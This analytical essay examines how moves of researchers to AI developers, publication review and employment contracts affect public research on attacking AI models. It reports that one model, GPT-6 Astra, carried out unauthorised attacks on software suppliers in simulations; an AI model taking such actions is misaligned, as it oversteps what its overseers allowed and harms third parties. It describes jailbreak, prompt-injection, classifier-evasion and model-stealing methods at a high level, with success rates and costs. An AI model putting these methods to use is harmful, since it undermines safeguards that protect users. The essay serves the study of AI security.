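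Only three of the 28 tools in the sample were built for large language models, and nearly nine-tenths of the attacks they support are evasion attacks, which alter an input to fool a finished model. Owotogbe and colleagues also kept only the ten most popular results for each search term, which puts newer tools at a disadvantage. People who attack chatbots by writing ordinary text may not need a toolbox at all. The sample therefore provides good evidence about research on image classifiers but very little about research on jailbreaks and prompt injection, where most of the field's recent effort has gone.

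Open models, a second kind of public resource, may be harmed more. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, warned that the departures would weaken Western work on them, according to 张. One Stanford professor who left for Meta in July had supervised the student who developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Robustness researchers outside companies depend on open models because they can inspect their internals. They can also inspect Chinese ones, so a shortage of American open models would hurt them less than it would hurt American industry.

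### A hypothetical loss of papers

A simple calculation shows how much the size of the loss depends on who leaves. It is hypothetical, and it borrows the 65% figure from AI research as a whole. If the people who leave wrote a share $s$ of a field's papers, and each of them then publishes a fraction $r$ less, the field's output falls by

$$s \times r$$

Suppose that all of a field's researchers work at universities, 10% of them leave for companies, and the field loses 65% of the papers they would have written. If they were average researchers who wrote 10% of the field's papers, its output falls by 0.10 × 0.65, or 6.5%. If they wrote 40% of the papers, it falls by 0.40 × 0.65, or 26%.

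A field could plausibly lose 10% of its researchers. At the 2021 rate of 3.4% a year, this would take about three years if nobody returned and nobody new arrived. The 40% is a guess, but the people who leave are unlikely to be average, since Jurowetzki et al. found that highly cited early-career researchers were the most likely to leave. In the narrower area of re-testing other people's defences, the same few names recur so often that 40% may be too low.

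The calculation covers everything the researchers publish, regardless of employer. The number of university papers falls further, because anything the departed researchers still write now comes from a company.

| Share of the field's papers the leavers wrote | Fall in all papers | Fall in papers from universities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 40% | 26% | 40% |

The column showing the fall in all papers matters for scientific progress, since a good attack is useful wherever its inventor works, while the column for university papers matters for whether outsiders can check the developers' claims.

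The 9,000 papers on image classifiers that Carlini mentioned come to roughly 900 a year. A fall of 6.5% would remove about 60 papers a year and a fall of 26% about 230. If the remaining researchers increased their output by 10% a year, they would make up the 6.5% loss within a year and the 26% loss in a little over three. A rise in the total number of robustness papers, which is quite possible, would therefore not rule out harm from the departures. The total should be compared with what the field would have produced if the researchers who left had stayed.

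The formula also assumes that each paper has one author. Suppose a professor has six students who each write two papers a year with her, so her name is on twelve. She leaves for a company, and her output falls by 65%, to about four. The field loses those eight papers only if her students stop writing them. It may lose none if they find another supervisor and keep writing, or more than eight if they drop out or follow her to the company. The economists' figure measures the change in a person's own publications, so it doesn't show what happened to the students.

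### Why the calculation misses lost training

A professor's last students keep graduating after she leaves, so a departure in 2023 would not reduce the number of graduates until around 2029. A count of papers or graduates made in 2026 would therefore miss most of the effect of the moves since ChatGPT's release, even if that effect were large.

Suppose a professor leaves for a developer for three years, and three students who would have joined her never do. If they had chosen jobs as AI graduates did in 2022, two would have gone to industry, and perhaps one in every two such groups of three would have produced a new university researcher. Companies would therefore lose more trained people than universities would. Developers that hire professors are reducing their own future supply of staff, but no single developer has much reason to stop, since its rivals would hire the graduates those professors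 trained.

In principle, other professors can take on the missing students. Universities had plenty of AI students in 2021, but they lack people to supervise them and equipment for them to use. A professor with eight students can accept a ninth, but the ninth will get less of her time, and that time is most of the training in a field where beginners learn to attack by watching somebody good at it. A count of doctorates would not show the difference, because a student supervised for an hour a month counts the same as one supervised for an hour a day.

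### Why fewer papers might not mean worse research

The calculation gives every paper the same weight, so a defence that fails within a year counts as much as the attack that breaks it. Carlini thought that the 9,000 papers on image classifiers had brought very little progress. If he was right, a field could lose a quarter of its output and be no worse off, provided the lost papers were the least useful ones. Conferences with fewer weak defences to review might even catch more of the mistakes, since few reviewers know how to check a defence.

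The companies hire people with a record of finding flaws that others missed, so the loss probably falls more on strong papers than on weak ones. Universities have probably lost a disproportionate share of the researchers who show why defences fail, while keeping most of those who write the defences that later fail.

The growing cost of research has a similar effect. According to ifanr, universities working alone built about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and fewer than 10% in the 2020s. Their robustness researchers now mostly study models made by others, and can study them closely only if the maker allows it or releases the weights. They may publish as many papers as before, and the papers may be sound, but if the work is on smaller and older models, the public would learn less from it about the products it uses.

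The best evidence of a decline in importance would be a lack of re-tests, but this is hard to detect because a defence that nobody has attacked looks the same as one that works. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and their co-authors broke 12 recent defences in a single paper. Without it, the field would have published only one paper fewer that year, but the near-zero attack success rates reported for most of the 12 would still stand.

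## What researchers inside developers may publish

When a company researcher breaks a defence, the public learns of it only if her employer lets her publish. What the public loses when a researcher moves from a university to a developer therefore depends largely on how strictly the developer reviews publications. If review is light, she can keep publishing and the main loss is the students she would have trained, but if it is strict, her most useful findings may never leave the company.

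### From draft to release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to publish their rules for approving staff papers. Outsiders know about the approval process only from former employees and press reports, mostly about Google DeepMind.

A researcher at Google DeepMind needs several approvals to publish a draft, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com summary of Financial Times reporting. Reviewers there may also care about the wording. When Carlini left DeepMind, he wrote that scientific papers should have neither the puff of a press release nor the hedging of a legal brief, and that the company's leaders did not share this belief. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research until October 2024, said OpenAI was so high-profile, and its outputs "reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to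 publish on everything he thought important, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*.

The reviewers can presumably approve the draft, ask for changes, hold it or refuse it. Google DeepMind holds some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months, according to the Financial Times report that Nolan describes. If the paper reveals a flaw in a product in use, the researcher should also warn the product's developer and allow time for a fix, commonly 90 days. The paper appears after six months if both periods run at once, or after about nine if she can't warn anyone until the hold ends, and by then the developer may have replaced the model she tested.

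### Why a company may hold back an attack paper

Preventing misuse is the most defensible reason to restrict publication. Criminals can use a working attack described in a paper until the developer repairs the flaw. This reason is much weaker after the repair, so it justifies delaying a paper better than refusing permission to publish it.

Competition can justify withholding research for much longer, because a rival can use a good training method for years. Attack papers seldom contain such methods, but an explanation of why an attack failed may reveal how a company trains its models or arranges its filters. Papers about copying models are the most sensitive. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, Google says it has blocked frequent attempts by companies and researchers to clone its technology, so a paper on how to do this would concern both its security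 and its business.

Legal exposure is the least documented reason. CXOToday reported that a Google DeepMind team got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data, including personal information and passages of copyrighted text. A company that published the same finding about its own model would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it. Attacking a rival's product carries a different legal risk, because it may break the rival's terms of use.

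Reputational concerns apply to papers that make the company's product look bad, and the consequences can go well beyond embarrassment. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reportedly got past some of Fable 5's restrictions, and Amazon's chief executive had talked to officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed on the same page as Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

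Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that the technique could also affect other companies' models. A published paper would have let outsiders check whether the jailbreak was narrow. But a manager who remembers the episode will probably be more reluctant to approve the next paper on a jailbreak of the company's own model.

### How Google's researchers published an attack on ChatGPT

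Company staff can attack a rival's product and publish the result. For example, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that an ordinary customer could copy part of a closed commercial model by sending it queries. Nine of the 14 authors, including Carlini and Nasr, worked at Google DeepMind. Two, including Tramèr, were at ETH Zürich, and the University of Washington, McGill University and OpenAI each had one.

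"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes how researchers recovered a model's final layer, the last of the large tables of numbers it uses to turn a request into an answer. For under $20, they copied the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This also revealed the models' width, a measure of size that OpenAI had never confirmed. It was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. They estimated that copying its final layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for another, but did not do it, to protect the weights.

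The team saw no immediate harm in someone knowing one layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second. But nobody had previously extracted precise information about the internals of a deployed language model, and most people, including the team, had thought such attacks were impractical.

According to the team's web post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the interfaces companies sell. They built a working version in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. After a 90-day wait Google changed its interface, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the team then released the paper. The changes made the attack more expensive but did not rule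 it out. Anthropic had never offered the feature the attack relied on, so it had nothing to repair.

OpenAI gave permission before the team extracted anything from its models, and it confirmed that the widths were right. The team deleted the data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, the team did not publish the width of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models. The team published the widths of three other models because OpenAI had retired them and publishing the widths could no longer do harm.

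The attack also applied to Google's PaLM-2, but Carlini and colleagues report measurements only for five OpenAI models because no other production models "were able to receive advance permission". The team, which included nine Google employees, therefore got permission from OpenAI but apparently not from Google. Google didn't necessarily refuse, since its approval may have come too late.

The team defended publication by arguing that the flaw existed whether or not they reported it, and that attackers were likely to find it too. They had good evidence for the second point, because Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same flaw at about the same time. Others could also build on the result. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, a theoretical paper from November 2024, cites it among the attacks that had already recovered parts of language models.

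### Disclosure, embargo and suppression

The model-stealing paper came out three months after the warnings and omitted one kind of number. The omission hardly affected readers' ability to judge the attack, because they still learned that it worked, what it cost and which companies had been vulnerable. This was not suppression, which would have meant withholding the paper or its finding.

An embargo such as Google DeepMind's ends in publication, as coordinated disclosure does, but the delay protects the employer's lead over its rivals and does not help users. It can leave users worse off if the developer of the vulnerable product learns of the flaw only after the six-month embargo ends.

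Until a paper is published, outsiders can't tell whether it has been delayed or suppressed. The day before the model-stealing paper came out, it was as invisible to them as a paper Google had banned. An endless series of short delays would also amount to suppression, even if each had a good reason.

The paper was also less independent than it looks. The team asked for OpenAI's consent before testing, and OpenAI could have kept its models out of the paper by refusing. The nine Google authors presumably needed their employer's approval to publish. To their credit, both companies allowed publication, but either might have blocked the paper or removed much of its content.

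### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

Carlini's note of March 2025 is the best first-hand account of publication review. He wrote that Google Brain had been "a dream job" when he joined in 2018, because he could do open research on the problems he thought most important. By the time he left, after Brain merged with DeepMind, getting a paper approved had become considerably harder. He blamed DeepMind's leaders and praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

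He wrote that outsiders might have thought he was publishing without trouble, but he had managed it only through his "willingness to just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". His publication record is therefore a poor guide to what the company allowed. A junior colleague with the same results would have had less standing to ignore the rules and would have risked more by doing so.

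He believed that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn in little time. He had made suggestions to his Google colleagues but saw no compelling public interest in publishing his specific complaints, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company ever refused one of his papers or only made approval slow and tiresome. His description fits either possibility, since he called the leaders' attitude "mildly annoying" but also said he could no longer do his most important work effectively.

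On 1 April, less than a month later, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced the six-month embargo and stricter vetting. The report relied on seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or show its main model, Gemini, doing worse than rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Nolan's summary of the report, papers that exposed weaknesses in the company's products had become particularly hard to publish.

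The company answered that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. This general assurance does not contradict any of the scientists' specific claims.

Researchers also told the newspaper that the company had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News. This is surprising, because embarrassing a rival should help Google. Managers may have feared that OpenAI would publish weaknesses in Google's models in return, or that readers would dismiss such a paper as marketing. If the claim is right, there is less reason to expect developers' staff to make up for the loss of outside researchers by testing one another's products.

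The Financial Times report seems to confirm Carlini's account, but the two may not be independent. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and it isn't public whether Carlini was one of them or whether his note had prompted others to talk. The seven scientists were describing the company's research as a whole, much of which has nothing to do with attacks. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, worried instead that the company would release projects as important as its protein-folding system AlphaFold less readily.

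### Anthropic and OpenAI

Carlini was drawn to Anthropic by the chance to influence models before release and by its practice, as he understood it, of publishing its safety research and withholding only its work on training and products. He added that some security staff have the job of applying known good practice to the product, and that not all of them should be writing papers.

He wrote this before starting the job, so his note describes what Anthropic promised a famous researcher it wanted to hire. Others might not get the same assurances. The policy also doesn't settle whether researchers may publish a paper that explains why a jailbreak works on Claude. Such a paper is safety research, but it may reveal something about how Anthropic trained Claude, which the company keeps confidential.

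Anthropic has made firmer promises about its own reports. It publishes a system card describing a model's abilities and risks with each release, and expects to publish a broader risk report every three to six months. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its plans for safety work, has a redacted and an unredacted version. Anthropic says the unredacted version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. These commitments cover the company's reports about itself and give individual researchers no right to publish findings that it would rather keep quiet.

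At OpenAI, the public complaints have come from people who work on policy and economics. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had become more guarded about research suggesting that AI could harm the economy, and that at least two members of its economics team had left (Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*). OpenAI replied that the team "conducts rigorous analysis" and that its work helps the public understand where AI brings benefits and where it may cause disruption (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). None of this concerned attack papers, but it is relevant because an attack on ChatGPT would be similarly bad news for the company.

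In January OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy that protects employees' right to raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company rules, including through protected disclosures, which are reports that the law shields from retaliation. This right is narrower than a right to publish, because a report may go only to a manager or a regulator. In September OpenAI (2026) promised to stay open about how far AI is speeding up its own research, while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". Outsiders cannot check how the company strikes that balance. That autumn it fired three safety researchers over its rules on sensitive information, which may have made their colleagues more careful about what they show to outsiders.

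### Contracts that outlast the job

A researcher who leaves a developer no longer needs its approval to publish, but a confidentiality agreement may still restrict what she can say. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had just left Google DeepMind, posted a clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it "forbids any criticism forever". Some current staff in Britain then found the same clause in their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

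A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that new hires' terms no longer restrict criticism after they leave. Google has not changed existing contracts, so current staff have only the executive's assurance. British law voids such a clause insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure, which must be in the public interest and tend to show a problem such as a crime, a breach of the law or a danger to health or safety.

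Suppose a researcher with the old clause moves from Google DeepMind to a British university and discovers that Gemini can be tricked into sending its users' emails to strangers. She could argue that the flaw puts people's legal rights at risk, so the law might protect her. If she found instead that Gemini was easier to jailbreak than Claude, customers would want to know, but she would find it harder to show a failure of the kind the law requires.

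A researcher who leaves a developer also has to keep its secrets. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) notes that commercially sensitive knowledge can be hard to separate from an employee's accumulated experience. Someone who spent three years building Gemini's filters knows where to attack them, and would find it difficult to prove that she had worked out an attack without using confidential information. The best-informed outside attackers may therefore be the most exposed to legal threats.

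Non-competes, which bar people from working for rivals for a time after they leave, cause a different loss. Google DeepMind has reportedly enforced non-competes of six to 12 months on some AI researchers, who stay on full salary with no work to do (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Those bound for up to a year were in Britain, according to a Business Insider report relayed in TechRider.ro's *Google plătește unii angajați din domeniul AI să nu facă nimic* (2025). Nando de Freitas, a vice-president for AI at Microsoft, wrote that every week someone at DeepMind asked him "in despair" how to escape. As an executive at a rival that was hiring, he had an interest in weaker non-competes.

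English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs, but the law sets no maximum length. The British government announced in October 2026 that it would restrict non-competes and expects to set out the details in early 2027. California bans them, while a proposed US federal ban is on hold after court defeats, according to Mondaq's *Non-competes*. California's ban may help explain how Nasr could move from OpenAI, a Californian company, to Anthropic without waiting a year.

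The loss to public research, even over a year, may be small if the researcher would otherwise have joined another developer and published little. It is larger if she would have published attacks during that year. The reports concern moves to rivals and don't establish whether the same contracts would delay a move to a university.

### How to look for papers that nobody published

Outsiders can't count the papers a company has stopped. If its staff write $W$ attack papers in a year and it approves a share $a$ of them, the public sees

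$$P = W \times a$$

and learns neither $W$ nor $a$. Twelve published papers could be all twelve that the staff wrote or a third of 36. A company's own log of refusals would give too low a count as well, because a researcher who expects a refusal may not write the paper. And $P$ can fall without any censorship, if managers move people from research to product work.

The papers that did come out offer some indirect evidence, especially in their choice of target.

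| Work | Company authors | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2 of 6 | Open models, then chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
| Training-data study reported by CXOToday | Google DeepMind | ChatGPT and open models |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 9 of 14; OpenAI, 1 | Five OpenAI models |
| Prompt-injection study reported by SecurityBrief UK | Google DeepMind | Gemini |
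| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 9 of 14 | 12 published defences |

These papers show that company staff do sometimes publish attacks on commercial products. The 2025 paper, which has six Google DeepMind authors, came out six months after the Financial Times report, so the new rules did not end such work. But its attacks were on other people's defences. Only the Gemini study is mainly about the staff's own product, and according to SecurityBrief UK, that team presented the weakness together with a plan for making Gemini more resilient. Such a paper is probably much easier to get approved than one that reports only the weakness.

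Five well-known papers are not a representative sample. A proper test would require collecting all the attack papers that developers' staff have published since 2022 and recording whether each one attacks the employer's current model, a rival's current model or neither. Papers on retired models should form a separate group, since a company loses little when its staff expose flaws in a product it no longer sells.

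University papers would serve as a baseline. Suppose that half of the university papers attacking current commercial models include Gemini. If Google's staff published 20 such papers and chose their targets in the same way, about ten should include Gemini, and the chance of four or fewer doing so would be less than one in a hundred. Publication review could explain a count that low, but staff who find a flaw in their own product can also report it to a colleague and have it repaired, and may see no need for a paper. If Google also holds back papers on OpenAI's weaknesses, its staff will publish fewer attacks on both companies' models, and a simple comparison between the two would miss the effect of review. An unusually high share of papers on open-weight models would then be a better sign of it.

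The age of the models in each paper would help distinguish delayed papers from refused ones. Papers usually list the model versions tested, so one could measure the gap between a model's release and the paper's. If the gap for Google DeepMind's papers grew by about six months after April 2025, while the gap for university papers stayed the same, the embargo would be the likely cause. A fall in the number of papers with no change in the gap would fit refusals better, though it would also fit the departure of people like Carlini and Terzis.

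One could also follow researchers who leave. If they tend to publish attacks on their former employer's models soon after leaving, and rarely did so before, the employer was probably restricting what they published. So few are known to have left that two or three papers could change the result. A contract that forbids criticism after departure would also make a strict employer look like one whose staff had nothing to report.

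## Who still attacks AI models from outside

Publication review would matter less if outsiders could find the same flaws and publish them without permission. The employers behind the field's best-known attack papers are a first indication of how many such people are left.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke ten methods of detecting altered pictures while both were at Berkeley. Recent papers come from government and nonprofit organisations. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described an attack on safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI use in their products. For the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four developers in *AI Security Leaderboard*.

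| Paper | Authors' employers at the time | Target | Tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Berkeley | Published detectors of altered images | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | MIT, Berkeley | Published defences for image classifiers | 9 | 7, one of them in part |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Stanford, Google, Tübingen, MIT | Published defences for image classifiers | 13 | 13 |
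| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Carnegie Mellon, Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind, Bosch | Chatbot models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 3 developers | 3, though Claude rarely |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich, Northeastern, HackAPrompt, AI Sequrity Company | Defences for language models | 12 | 12 |
| AISI, February 2026 | AISI | Safeguards in use at Anthropic and OpenAI | 2 | 2 |
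| *Claudini*, 2026 | MATS, Imperial College London, institutes in Tübingen | A model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | FAR.AI | Flagship models | 4 | 2 |

Developers employed none of the authors on the first two papers, one of four in 2020, two of six in 2023 and nine of 14 in 2025. Carlini co-wrote all five papers, so the trend partly follows his own career. Without him, the count is none in 2020 and one of five in 2023, but it still jumps to eight of 13 in 2025.

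The 2026 papers came from outside the developers, and two of them broke systems that the public was using. The 2025 paper, which had the most company authors, dealt mainly with defences that other people had published. Eight well-known papers are a poor sample of the field, but they suggest that developers' staff and outsiders now attack different targets.

Attackers can also show that a defence holds. In 2018, two defences survived the attacks by Athalye and colleagues. One was the training method by Madry and others, which still classified 47% of the altered pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues concluded that their attacks did not contradict the claims made for the method.

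### The 2025 re-test of twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues thought researchers were testing defences for language models even less well than they had tested defences for image classifiers ten years earlier. Researchers usually either reused a fixed list of old attacks or ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to their own defence. The team chose 12 defences of four kinds. Some add instructions to the model's input, some train the model on examples of attacks, some put a separate filter in front of it, and some rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know.

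All the attacks follow one loop. The attacker proposes some wording, scores how well it worked against the defended model, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write new ones. The team built four versions:

- Carlini, at Anthropic, used the gradient search from the 2023 jailbreak paper.
- Nasr, at OpenAI, trained a language model to write attacks, and rewarded it when they worked. It had 32 sessions of five tries on each test case.
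- Sitawarin, at Google DeepMind, had a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts again and again.
- Schulhoff and Michael Ilie, of HackAPrompt, ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people tried to trick AI assistants in 40 challenges, and they could watch the assistant's reasoning as it read their text.

The team then picked the versions most likely to work against each defence.

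| Defence | How it works | Success of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text for the model | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt that a program has tuned against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 100% |
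| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters text | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filters text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the assistant again on a harmless request and compares its actions | 95% |

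These figures are not strictly comparable, because the team tested most defences the way their designers had. For Data Sentinel, the figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's, and it was about as high as for a model with no defence. Against MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

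The contestants beat every challenge. On a set of cases where the team could compare the two, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. This compares one program with hundreds of people, only one of whom has to succeed. If each of 500 people had just a 1% chance of breaking a defence, and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed 99.3% of the time. The contest therefore shows that working attacks exist, but not that a typical contestant is better than the program. The distinction hardly matters to a defender, since one person can share a jailbreak with everyone else.

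The team assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, which a company would want to know when deciding whether a cheap filter is worth having. Nasr and colleagues think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Whether company staff can replace outside attackers

On paper, this team does badly on the five tests of independence. Most of the authors were paid by developers, and they presumably needed three companies' approval to publish, any of which could have delayed the paper. Access was less of a problem because most of the defences were public. But Nasr's attack program started from a closed model with no safety training, which few university groups could obtain. They could use an open model instead, perhaps with weaker results.

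Several authors attacked defenses in which they or their employers had a stake. The team, which included Google DeepMind staff, broke Google's Model Armor while it was protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sitawarin had helped design StruQ, and Schulhoff had published the version of Prompt Sandwiching that the team tested. Kolter, by then an OpenAI director, had helped design Circuit Breakers, which Nasr broke while working for OpenAI.

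The designers got a publication out of breaking their own defences, a year or more after those defences came out, so Carlini's 2020 complaint that nobody gains by doing this did not apply. Re-testing old defences together may be a good way to get designers to attack their own work.

The results themselves are hard to doubt, since the team checked every successful attack by hand. A conflict of interest would have more effect on the choice of targets. Apart from Model Armor, the list contains none of the safeguards that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had built for their own chatbots. When the team criticised developers for testing against fixed lists of attacks, it cited Meta and xAI, neither of which had an author on the paper. (It also cited a paper that Sitawarin had co-written.)

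Company staff who break published defences do a different job from outsiders who break company models. Someone building an email assistant who plans to protect it with PromptGuard, which anyone can download, learns from the 2025 paper that a determined attacker will get through. Someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude learns much less, because the paper doesn't test the safeguards around those products. The developers also make claims about those safeguards, and only people who are free to attack the products can check the claims without the developer's consent.

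### Public institutes

AISI provided the best recent example of such a check. Anthropic and OpenAI protect some models with classifiers, separate models that read a conversation and block it if it looks harmful. An attacker learns only whether the classifier blocked a message, and a good classifier blocks nearly every attack, so the attacker has trouble telling whether a change has helped.

AISI's program starts with harmless text and gradually blends in more of the harmful question. At each stage it looks for versions that the classifier blocks on some attempts but not others, because small improvements in the attack will show up with those.

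People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers and found only one fully successful method. AISI's program beat the classifiers with about 660,000 queries, costing about $330. Against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5, it needed 800,000 queries, costing $210. The attacks also worked on questions that the program had not used to develop them. AISI scored the answers by checking for specific technical details. The average score was 68% for Anthropic's system, after some extra prompting, and 75.6% for OpenAI's. Both companies confirmed that this was the first automated attack of its kind they knew of.

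The price is misleadingly low. AISI spent months developing the method, and says that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI also used accounts that the companies would not ban, whereas an ordinary customer who triggered so many warnings would probably lose the account. AISI's staff are independent of the developers in employment, payment and ownership, but they needed unusual access to get this result.

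AISI warned both companies before publishing, and withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the method to make misuse harder, which also makes it harder for universities to repeat the work. Both companies developed countermeasures, but in May *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that the attack still got past Anthropic's latest classifier in 92–100% of tries on three Claude models. The models lost less than 5% of their ability under the attack.

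The countermeasures may still have helped. AISI had recommended looking for suspicious patterns across many messages, which could catch an attacker who was still searching for a working attack. The May test counted only whether a finished attack got through, so it wouldn't have measured that kind of protection.

Public institutes can work with developers for years. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that FAR.AI published, the leader of AISI's red team said the team had worked with most frontier developers over two years, including on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. He also said the subject is confusing from outside, because posts on social media make jailbreaks seem easy while some company papers make them seem hard. An institute that sees both the products and the attacks can clear up this confusion if it is willing to publish.

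AISI's red team also studies how models behave when nobody is attacking them. This was the subject of three of the five posts by the team that AISI lists between October 2025 and April 2026. The other two, the one on classifiers and a study of poisoned training data with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, were about attacks on models. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Studying model behaviour is important, but it leaves a red team less time to find jailbreaks.

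### Nonprofits

A nonprofit can credibly rank companies, which a rival company could hardly do. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text, mostly from papers, public code and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million jailbreaks. In July 2026 the team tested each of four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by experts. It counted a jailbreak as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

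| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert combinations mostly exposed the same weaknesses as the random ones, but more reliably. A small organisation can therefore tell which products are weak without a famous attacker, at least when the weaknesses are this large.

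The zeros are weaker evidence. If the 1,000 random combinations were a fair sample, finding none that worked is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or some 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, including AISI's, and they say that passing their test doesn't make a model secure. A nonprofit running adaptive attacks on commercial models would risk being banned, as any other customer would.

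Nonprofits also work with the companies they judge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers and thanks FAR.AI, AISI and AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, for red-teaming it. Six months later FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's model. The simplest explanation is that the red-teaming helped Anthropic improve its safeguards, as intended. But a ranking would be easier to interpret if it also showed which developers had received such help.

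Outsiders who have no access to a product can build a substitute. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues considered the security of companies' layered safeguards unclear, so staff at FAR.AI and AISI built an open version and attacked it. FAR.AI's summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, reports that the layers gave significant protection against conventional attacks but still had vulnerabilities. Outsiders can examine every layer of such a copy, but a vulnerability in the copy may not exist in the product.

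### University groups and individual testers

University groups can attack any published defence or open-weight model without permission, as the partly university-based *Claudini* team did with Meta's model in 2026. Universities also train more new attackers than any other group in this section.

Academics still have good career reasons to publish attacks. Zhang found 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers from security conferences among the works cited in 16 review articles. At USENIX Security, the ratio of attack to defence papers was 3.5 to one. Zhang argues that showing a system can fail is often an academic problem, while making it robust can become an industrial one. If so, universities will probably keep producing attackers even while companies hire them. Review articles are slow to pick up recent papers, though, so these counts can't show what has happened since ChatGPT's release.

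University groups have the most trouble attacking closed products. A student could afford the $330 that AISI spent attacking Anthropic's classifiers, but she would also need Anthropic to agree not to ban her account. She could still try ordinary jailbreaks by hand, as many people do.

There are many individual testers, and they did well in the 2025 contest. They did much worse against Anthropic's classifiers, with one full success in 3,700 hours. At one attempt a minute, that would be 222,000 attempts, a third of what AISI's program needed. Individuals seem best at finding holes in defences that have many, whereas a strong filter may take months of organised work to break.

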